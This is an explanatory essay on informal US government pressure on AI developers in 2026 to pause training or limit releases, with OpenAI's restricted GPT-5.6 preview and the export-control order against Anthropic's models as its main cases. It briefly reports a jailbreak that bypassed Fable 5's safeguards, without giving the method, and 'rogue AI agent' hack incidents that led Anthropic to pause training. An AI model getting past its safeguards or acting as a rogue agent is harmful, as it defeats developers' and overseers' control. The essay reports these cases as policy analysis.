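# Informal government pressure on AI developers to pause training

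## What informal pressure is and how it differs from an order

Informal government pressure is any attempt by officials to change a company's conduct without a legally binding order. American officials have used it on steelmakers, banks, department stores and social media platforms. In 2026 they used it on the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, chiefly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

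Suppose an official in Washington learns that an AI company is training a model she considers dangerous, and she wants the training to stop this week. Congress has passed no law specifically for that purpose, but she can still publicly call on the company to stop, phone its chief executive, offer something in return, hint that she will make things difficult for the company, or actually do so. None of this legally obliges the company to stop. If it does, the result is a voluntary pause, meaning that the company itself decided to halt, however much pressure it faced. A formal order, by contrast, is a binding command under a statute or other legal power, which penalties or a court can enforce.

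Jawboning is the part of informal pressure that consists of words, such as requests, criticism, hints or threats, used in place of law. The legal scholar Lakier, in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, describes it as pressing others into actions that officials "either cannot or do not want to compel". An official who could issue an order but prefers to talk can still issue it if talking fails, while an official with no such power relies on the company's goodwill or its fear of something else she controls. Lakier's early example is President Kennedy, whose critics accused him of jawboning in the early 1960s when he used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel companies to an agreement on prices. Most recent writing on the subject concerns social media and speech, but the steel case is closer to pressure to pause a training run,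 because Kennedy wanted to change an industrial decision rather than what anyone published.

### From public appeal to formal order

The official's options form a scale. The sentences in the right-hand column are invented.

| Step | What the official does | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | Urges a course of action in the open | "I hope any company training at this scale will stop and take stock." |
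| Private request | Asks one company directly | "Could you hold Monday's run until our people have talked to yours?" |
| Promised benefit | Offers something for compliance | "Pause until March and we will move your data-centre permits to the front of the queue." |
| Threat | Links refusal to a penalty | "If the run is still going on Friday, I will ask our lawyers to go through your export filings." |
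| Imposed sanction | Carries out a penalty | "You went on training, so the department has ended your contract as of today." |
| Formal order | Commands, under a legal power | "Under section 12 of the Act you must halt the run by noon tomorrow or pay a daily fine." |

Only a formal order makes it unlawful to continue training. A sanctioned company can continue and bear the loss, even though a sanction may look like an order. The "Act" in the last row does not exist. In November 2026, California lawmakers were closer than Congress to passing one. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that month on state proposals that included emergency shutdowns, but these had not become law.

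Most of the steps had some counterpart in 2026. The nearest thing to a public appeal about training came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, though he was declining to act more than appealing. He told Fox News that a company that thinks its technology is unsafe can simply stop and needs nobody to force it, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). White House offices privately asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to customers whom the government approved one by one, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Emil Michael, vice chair of a federal AI task force, said that export controls would probably return for a company that does not "cooperate". The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* treats the remark as possible jawboning. The Pentagon went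 further and imposed a sanction on Anthropic that *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls unconstitutional. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a formal order about foreign nationals' access to its models.

The steps are hard to separate because the same words can have a different effect depending on who says them. *The Future of Government Pressure on Social Media Platforms* (Volokh, 2024) collects letters that show this. In 1980 a New York City welfare administrator asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked welfare recipients, and called their cooperation "a genuine public service". He had no enforcement power over the stores, and a federal appeals court considered his letter only persuasion. Years later the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about a sign he found offensive, and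 mentioned in passing that the company "derives substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there. The same court thought a jury could find that to be a threat, although he did not regulate billboards either.

Volokh explains the difficulty with a point from labour law, that people who depend on a speaker for their living pick up implications that a disinterested listener would miss. An AI company that sells to federal agencies and needs federal permission to export depends on the government in this way. A vague statement can therefore belong to two levels of pressure at once. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that began work in October 2026, told AI companies to report incidents and added that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", which would leave a company's lawyers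 to guess at the penalty.

### Training, release and use

How hard an official must push depends on what she wants. She can ask a company to stop training a model, to delay releasing a finished one, or to release it to fewer people. The White House, for example, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until US systems were secure (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). She can also ask a company to tighten or loosen its limits on what customers may do with a model. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials wanted looser limits on military use.

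The documented federal pressure of 2026 concerned the release and use of models. The administration leaned against restricting training. On 29 September, President Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Companies did pause training that year, but they did so voluntarily. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents involving rogue AI agents, and that it was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause. Judging whether officials could get a training run stopped therefore means reasoning from cases about release and use, and a training run differs from a release in ways that make the inference shaky.

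A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further. Many thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its basic abilities and is the longest and most expensive (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Later stages refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. Engineers save copies of the weights during the run, so they can usually resume a halted run from the last copy.

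A request to "stop training" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which work should stop. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its developers intend). UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. An official who asked only for a pause could get a delay like this one, a halt to reinforcement learning on one model, or a stop to everything, and the company could truthfully call any of these a pause.

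She would also have trouble checking whether training had stopped. The company's own staff know what is running, but a data-centre operator or electricity supplier can see only that the chips are busy, and cannot easily tell from the load whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a similar point about Anthropic's delay, arguing that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. This slightly overstates the problem, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where, as the post concedes, a false statement carries legal risk. But a prospectus reveals a decision after the company has made it, so it does not help someone who needs to know what is running on a given day. According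 to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei says that Anthropic has embedded some evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. They could confirm a halt if their terms let them tell the government.

A release is easier to police than training because it is clear whether customers have the model. But a model that is finished and held back still exists, so a thief can copy its weights and the company's researchers can use it to help build its successor. Amodei has acknowledged the second problem. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Stopping the training run early prevents the stronger weights from being created.

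A training pause also sets the company back more than a delayed release does. A delayed release postpones income from one product, while a delayed training run can push back every model that builds on it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An official who asks for a training pause is therefore asking the company to give up more than officials did over releases in 2026, and has fewer ways to check whether the company complied.

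### The minimum of law

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits what government may do but not what private companies may do. Anthropic can decline to train a model, or refuse to sell one, without raising a constitutional question, but the question does arise when a government official pressures it to do so.

Lakier notes that courts have always treated much informal pressure as lawful, partly because an official who criticises a company is expressing a view. Volokh quotes a federal appeals court as saying that officials may condemn practices they have no authority to regulate. The limit is coercion, meaning conduct reasonably understood as a threat of adverse government action. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use such threats to punish or suppress speech. Whether training a model counts as speech is a separate, harder question.

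Finally, informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than an order, because courts normally review binding acts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, a company can usually challenge only a "final agency action", a completed decision with legal consequences. A telephone call rarely qualifies. Calvert (2026) writes in *The JAWBONE Act* that legislators publicly pass statutes that restrict speech, and courts can review them promptly, whereas jawboning often takes place in private calls and emails. People whom the pressure harms indirectly also have difficulty showing that they have a right to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had not done so.

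### The argument for speed

The case for informal pressure as a way to stop a training run quickly rests on four premises:

1. An official needs no statute in order to ask.
2. She needs no rulemaking, the procedure in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version.
3. She issues no order that the company could challenge in court.
4. She can withdraw the request, and the company can resume training, almost at once.

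If all four hold, a pause won by pressure should begin sooner than an ordered one.

A government plainly needs no statute to make a request. Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech* goes further, claiming that informal pressure on the right intermediaries can achieve nearly anything that legislation can. Events in 2026 gave the claim some support. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the administration had no authority to make companies submit frontier models for vetting. Yet that spring the White House had refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear, as the blogger thezvi observed in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. But a threat usually depends on some legal power, as Kennedy's did on antitrust law and defence contracts. The useful comparison is therefore between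 requests with no legal power behind them and requests backed by export controls, contracts or security clearances.

Informal pressure is faster than rulemaking, which commonly takes months or years, but an order issued under a power the government already holds can be about as fast as a telephone call. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June, for example, reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). That order concerned access to finished models, however, and no official had used a comparable power against a training run. As of July, the president had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct private industry for national defence (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, 2026). Informal pressure therefore has its clearest speed advantage where existing powers do not reach, which may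 include training.

A company has no order to challenge while an official is only talking. Once she cancels a contract or restricts exports, she has committed an official act, and the company can ask a court to set it aside. It can also take her to court over words alone if they amount to coercion, the issue in *Vullo*. When a rule is unpublished, companies have trouble contesting it and the public has trouble judging it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the advocacy group Protect Democracy had to sue for information about the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

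A pause that can be reversed quickly is less risky to request, because a mistaken one does little lasting damage. But a company that stopped by its own decision can also restart by its own decision, possibly without anyone outside noticing. The relevant evidence is how long the companies' own pauses lasted and who decided to end them.

All four premises concern how soon the official can make her request, but the company still has to agree to it. Axios wrote in July that AI companies needed to keep the government happy after what had happened to Anthropic. That is some reason to expect agreement, though the companies had been dealing with demands about releases rather than training. The clearest test of whether companies would agree is how they responded when officials asked for something without naming a penalty.

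## Requests that carry no stated penalty

A company may have several reasons to agree to a White House request that carries no stated penalty. It may want permits, contracts or a favourable rule later, and hope that officials will remember its help. It may not want to explain to customers and investors why it ignored a security warning. Its staff may share the officials' worry. Its executives may already want a delay, and the request lets them take one without admitting that the product wasn't ready. They may also fear what officials will do after a refusal, even if nobody has threatened to act.

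An official who wants a training run stopped needs to know which of the company's motives she is relying on. A company that shares her worry will stop only as long as it stays worried. One that hopes for a favour will weigh it against what it would lose by stopping. One that is afraid may agree to a bigger request, but only if officials have some power over it. There is some evidence of nearly all these motives in the best-documented case, OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

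### The GPT-5.6 request

The request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 came less than two weeks after a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos, according to a source quoted in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy were involved in the request. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) says the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. That claim depends on whether one counts the White House's refusal, earlier that spring, to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos.

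OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on 24 June, according to Stan, or in a memo on 25 June, according to Gold. He said OpenAI would first release the model to a short list of trusted partners, with the government approving access "customer by customer" during this preview. He added that OpenAI had told the government this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

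The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. It described the customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is milder than Altman's wording, since a company can share a list without needing approval. OpenAI also publicly objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, saying that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

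On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). On 9 July OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its three-model series, to the public. Quartz (2026) reported that it did so after the administration "approved a broad release".

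The restricted preview therefore lasted 13 days, and the public launch came 14 or 15 days after Altman told his staff. The government may have caused a shorter delay than that, because OpenAI had not announced an earlier date for general release and gave its own reasons for a phased one. It wrote that it was releasing in stages partly because benchmarks could not capture every way people might misuse the model. Either way, the government delayed a release and did not stop any training. OpenAI already had a working model, which its partners were using from the first day of the preview.

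OpenAI said it agreed because doing so would get the model to the public sooner. This makes most sense if the company thought the government could otherwise delay the release for longer, and the order against Anthropic had just shown one way to do that. OpenAI was also trying to win favour with the government. The News International relayed a report in early July that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake in the company. OpenAI was also considering a stock-market listing, which Semafor reported it might delay. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each consideration influenced its decision.

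The request was also easy to grant. OpenAI could keep selling to some customers, expected the restriction to end within weeks, and lost none of its technical progress. Its agreement in June is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a request to halt a training run.

### The executive order on voluntary review

The White House made its request to OpenAI while it was still building a procedure for such cases. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on reviewing advanced models on Thursday 21 May, but postponed it that day because he "didn't like certain aspects". He said the order could have been "a blocker" when the United States was ahead of China. The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The length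 of the review had also been in dispute. One version gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

So the companies were also pressing the government informally, with some success. The order Trump signed on 2 June set a maximum of 30 days, but it is less clear how much else he conceded. Mitchell describes the signed order as narrower than the shelved one, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical". They may be referring to different drafts.

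The final text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose ability to attack computer systems passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

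- ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access

The 30-day period comes before the first release to outside partners, so the public launch could come later. News reports that described the period as 30 days before release did not make this clear. The Next Web (2026) said the government's control over OpenAI's customer list went beyond the order. The order provided for choosing partners jointly, but not for the government to approve each one, and the framework for carrying out these provisions did not yet exist in June.

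Trump also specified in the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and development includes training. An official who wanted to stop a training run could learn about it through the framework if the developer chose to bring the model in early, but the framework would give the official no power to stop it.

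Law firms nevertheless advised their clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but points to the institutions the order creates, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) warns that participation may become an industry norm. If it does, customers will come to expect the review, and a developer that stays out will have to explain why to them, even without any threat from officials.

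Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which describes the administration's meeting with AI companies on 3 December, does not mention the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer that declines a review risks anything.

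### Who decides on a release

In July a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases by private companies. The official told CNBC that all cooperation was voluntary and that the companies decided when and how widely to release their models, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. That same month, Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models.

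The denial is legally accurate, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI chose to. It is harder to reconcile with Altman's account, in which the government was approving individual customers. Approving customers is arguably different from approving a release, but customers without approval had no access during the preview, so for them the effect was the same. The Quartz report that the administration "approved a broad release" contradicts the denial more directly, although the wording is Quartz's own.

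Both sides had reasons to keep the arrangement vague. If the White House had claimed the power to approve releases, it would have had to say where that power came from, and it would have shared the blame for any model it let through. OpenAI could tell customers that the government had caused the delay and still avoid setting a precedent that it needed permission.

The White House asked American AI companies to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, until the US had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, citing a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies".

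Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether they agreed. If they did, the effect on safety was mixed. Fewer people outside the United States would learn about a model's abilities while American systems were still vulnerable to it, but a team of independent testers would also start work later.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration moved from single requests to a general commitment, when Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also told federal agencies that day to refer to AI as "super intelligence".

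Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of supervision. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls apply during training as well as after release. This is the closest any of the administration's requests came to training. The companies agreed to monitor training but did not promise to stop it if they found something alarming.

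Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories accepted that its measures might one day become law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) places it at the light end of regulation and notes that Trump described it as self-policing. Several executives attended the White House meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is not clear that Trump asked them to sign, so the missing signatures do not show that a company could safely refuse him.

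The accord had no timetable until officials met the signatories again on 3 December, 65 days later. According to the White House statement carried by CNA, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. 凤凰网, citing Semafor, reported that nobody had yet fully defined the "critical areas" the controls are to cover.

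OpenAI changed its launch within days of a request in June, but it took two months to settle when the six competitors in the accord would start adopting good practice. OpenAI probably moved faster because officials wanted it to do one thing with one model on a known date, and they could see whether it had. An official who wanted training to stop would do better to name a training run and a date than to seek a general promise of restraint.

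### When virologists agreed to stop

The closest precedents for a requested halt to research come from virology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could use the published method to make a weapon. On the advice of its biosecurity board, the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details.

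On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in both journals that they would pause this kind of work for 60 days. No government had ordered the pause, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams, and the researchers knew that officials were deciding whether to keep funding such experiments. The pause covered work expected to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments on the strains that already spread between ferrets, but not studies of how easily natural strains spread. The researchers did not say how many projects had stopped.

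The 60-day pause lasted just over a year. The researchers extended it while governments worked out conditions for the experiments, and ended it on 23 January 2013 for countries that had settled those conditions. Laboratories in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, had to wait for a federal policy that came in February. So a voluntary pause can outlast its original term if the people observing it are waiting for a decision from their funders.

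On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the government would stop funding some new "gain-of-function" studies. The halt covered experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. Officials also encouraged scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whether or not they had federal money.

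The pause initially stopped 21 NIH-funded projects. Routine testing of natural viruses was exempt, and a funding agency could make an exception for research it considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH eventually let 10 of the 21 continue, including work on MERS needed to develop treatments. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after three years and two months, when the government adopted a new procedure for reviewing such experiments.

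| | 2012 H5N1 pause | 2014 gain-of-function pause | GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Researchers, under official scrutiny | White House and health department | White House |
| Money behind it | NIH grants | Federal research funding | None stated |
| What stopped | Experiments on H5N1 transmission; no count of projects | 21 NIH projects at first | General release of the models |
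| Exemptions | Study of natural strains | Natural viruses; 10 projects later resumed | Approved customers |
| Duration | About a year | Three years and two months | 13 days |

These cases show that researchers will stop promising work, sometimes for years, when officials and their own colleagues ask. But the government could back its 2014 request with its control of research funding, at least for scientists who depended on grants. An AI company pays for training with revenue and private investment, so the White House has no comparable grant to withhold. An AI company that stops alone may also lose customers to a rival that continues, whereas an idle virology laboratory loses time and perhaps credit for a discovery. The 2012 pause avoided a similar problem because most of the leading laboratories in a small field joined at once. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models,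 so a joint pause among them is at least conceivable.

### Informal guidance in China

Chinese regulators rely on informal requests more openly. People in finance call this window guidance, a term that once described the central bank privately telling commercial banks how much to lend. A regulator calls a company in, or telephones it, and explains what it would like to happen, often without putting anything in writing.

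The ride-hailing company Didi is a well-documented case. In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China's internet regulator had suggested to Didi, weeks before its planned New York listing, that it delay the listing and examine its data security. The regulator had not ordered Didi to stop, and the company went ahead on 30 June, raising about $4.4 billion. On 2 July the regulator announced a cybersecurity review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, then roughly $1.2 billion.

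After a case like that, Chinese officials don't need to spell out a penalty. American officials also gain from making an example of a company, as the order against Anthropic suggests, but a company they punish can go to an independent court. An unspoken threat will worry a company less if it expects to win there.

### Requests about training

No government is publicly known to have asked an AI company to stop a training run because of what the model might be able to do. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, but they presented those pauses as their own decisions. A private request could have gone unnoticed, since pausing a training run doesn't keep customers waiting. The GPT-5.6 request became public because Altman told his staff about it and customers were waiting for the model.

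In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Meta's compliance with European privacy law, asked the company to delay training its language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta said it was disappointed but agreed on 14 June, twelve days before its new policy was to take effect. It began training on the posts on 27 May 2025.

The commission was worried about people's data and left the rest of Meta's AI work alone. Meta released a more capable model, Llama 3.1, that July. Still, the case shows that a company will delay a specific piece of training for most of a year without a formal order. But the request was backed by the possibility of a penalty. Meta's lawyers would have known, without being told, that European law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for serious privacy violations.

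## Threats of regulation and enforcement

Irish officials did not have to mention a fine to Meta. Officials who do threaten a penalty would often rather not impose it, and hope the company will stop because it expects the penalty. Acting against a leading AI company may cut their own government off from its products, anger its customers and give a judge the chance to rule that they never had the power to act.

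A company threatened by an official has to guess whether she means what she says. She can make herself more believable by announcing a deadline that would be embarrassing to let pass, or by punishing one company so that the others take her next threat seriously. When officials don't carry out their threats, like the one in February 2026 to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, they make their later threats less believable.

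### When it pays to comply

A company that cared only about money would pause if

C < p × S + G

C is what the pause would cost the company, S is what the sanction would cost it, G is the value of officials' goodwill, and p is the probability that refusing will cause the sanction. If officials will penalise the company whether or not it pauses, p is zero, and even a ruinous penalty gives it no reason to pause.

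Suppose a company thinks its closest rival has a 50% chance of pausing. A six-week pause would cost the company $200 million if the rival also paused and $600 million if the rival kept training and took its customers, for an expected loss of $400 million. The figures here and in the table are invented, and the table's amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | C | p | S | G | p × S + G | Decision |
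|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's plans unknown | 400 | 30% | 1,000 | 150 | 450 | Pause |
| Rival keeps training | 600 | 30% | 1,000 | 150 | 450 | Continue |
| Rival's plans unknown, legal power in doubt | 400 | 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 300 | Continue |
| Rival pauses too, legal power in doubt | 200 | 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 300 | Pause |

Legal doubt halves p here because the company's lawyers think there is an even chance that a court will block the sanction before it does any damage. The rival's decision matters even more. If the rival keeps training, the company will pause only if it thinks the sanction is more than 45 per cent likely, but if the rival pauses, 5 per cent is enough. An official with weak legal powers may therefore achieve more by persuading the rival to pause than by threatening the company.

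Real companies also weigh other things. A company about to sell shares may give up more than the rule suggests to avoid a public fight, and executives may worry about their own liability. A company may also fear that giving in once will lead officials to ask for more, in which case G could be negative.

### Kennedy and the steel companies

President Kennedy's dispute with the steel companies in April 1962 is a classic case of officials using threats to reverse a business decision within days. His administration had helped the companies and the steelworkers' union agree on a modest labour contract, and he believed the companies would keep prices steady in return. On 10 April Roger Blough, chairman of US Steel, the largest producer, went to the White House and handed Kennedy a statement that the company would raise prices by about 3.5 per cent, or $6 a ton, from midnight. Bethlehem Steel, the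 second largest producer, and several other companies announced similar rises the next day.

Kennedy had no power to control prices. He denounced the executives at a press conference on 11 April, and his officials turned to powers that Congress had given them for other purposes. The Justice Department, under his brother Robert, began an antitrust investigation into whether the companies had colluded, and a grand jury issued subpoenas. FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to ask about a remark attributed to Bethlehem's president. The Pentagon moved to buy steel from companies that had not raised their prices, and ordered submarine armour plate from one of them, a small producer called Lukens Steel.

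On Friday 13 April Inland Steel announced that it would not raise prices, and Kaiser Steel followed. Bethlehem withdrew its increase that afternoon. US Steel did the same about two hours later, roughly 72 hours after Blough's visit.

Accounts differ on why US Steel withdrew its 1962 price increase. Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, who both wrote books about his presidency, emphasised the administration's campaign. The political scientist Grant McConnell, in *Steel and the Presidency, 1962*, thought the market had mattered more than the president. Demand for steel was weak, and customers could have moved to Inland, Kaiser or foreign mills. But the two explanations overlap, because officials had telephoned people they knew at Inland to urge the company not to raise prices. Inland's chairman, Joseph Block, said a rise at that time was not in the national interest. In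 its statement, US Steel mentioned both competition and the removal of an obstacle to good relations with the government.

If McConnell is right, the steel case is a poor guide to an AI pause. Kennedy wanted companies to charge less, and once a few did, the rest stood to lose customers if they refused, whereas a developer that stops training stands to lose customers by complying. Kennedy also needed only a few companies, with perhaps a seventh of the industry's capacity, to keep their prices down, but a single determined rival could make an AI pause too expensive for everyone else.

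The threatened antitrust case would have taken years to produce a penalty, but the Pentagon could redirect orders the same week. Washington gossip at the time was that Bethlehem expected the Navy to shut it out of bidding on three ships. Kennedy's success was also limited, since he let steel companies raise prices on selected products in April 1963.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 officials carried out their threat. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which a small group of organisations used to find flaws in software, but it had stronger safeguards to make it fit for general use. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that bypassed some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about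 it on 11 June.

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, an official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat". David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that he had refused (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone threatened Anthropic with export controls before the 90 minutes ran out.

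Anthropic's refusal makes sense if it thought a sanction was unlikely. A source close to the company told Axios that it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. No administration had used export controls in this way before, and Anthropic also thought the jailbreak was trivial. But officials believed they had given fair warning. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic to expect the launch to be the first test of the new executive order.

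The Commerce Department's letter arrived late that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Dawn. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It had resisted officials' requests for most of the day but complied with the order in less than five hours.

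Senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday 15 June, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said that the government wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. The two sides eventually agreed on a weaker standard. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in more than 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks more harmless requests than before.

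On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he revoked the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days.

The agreement went beyond the problem that prompted it. By Anthropic's account, every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration attack that Fable 5 had written for the Amazon researchers. The company still promised the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff for joint research and computing power for government tests. In his revocation letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export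 controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with federal agencies, so the order does not account for all of them.

### Legal doubt and the order

Several lawyers thought Commerce had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the public notice procedure that the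 statute requires for new controls on emerging technology.

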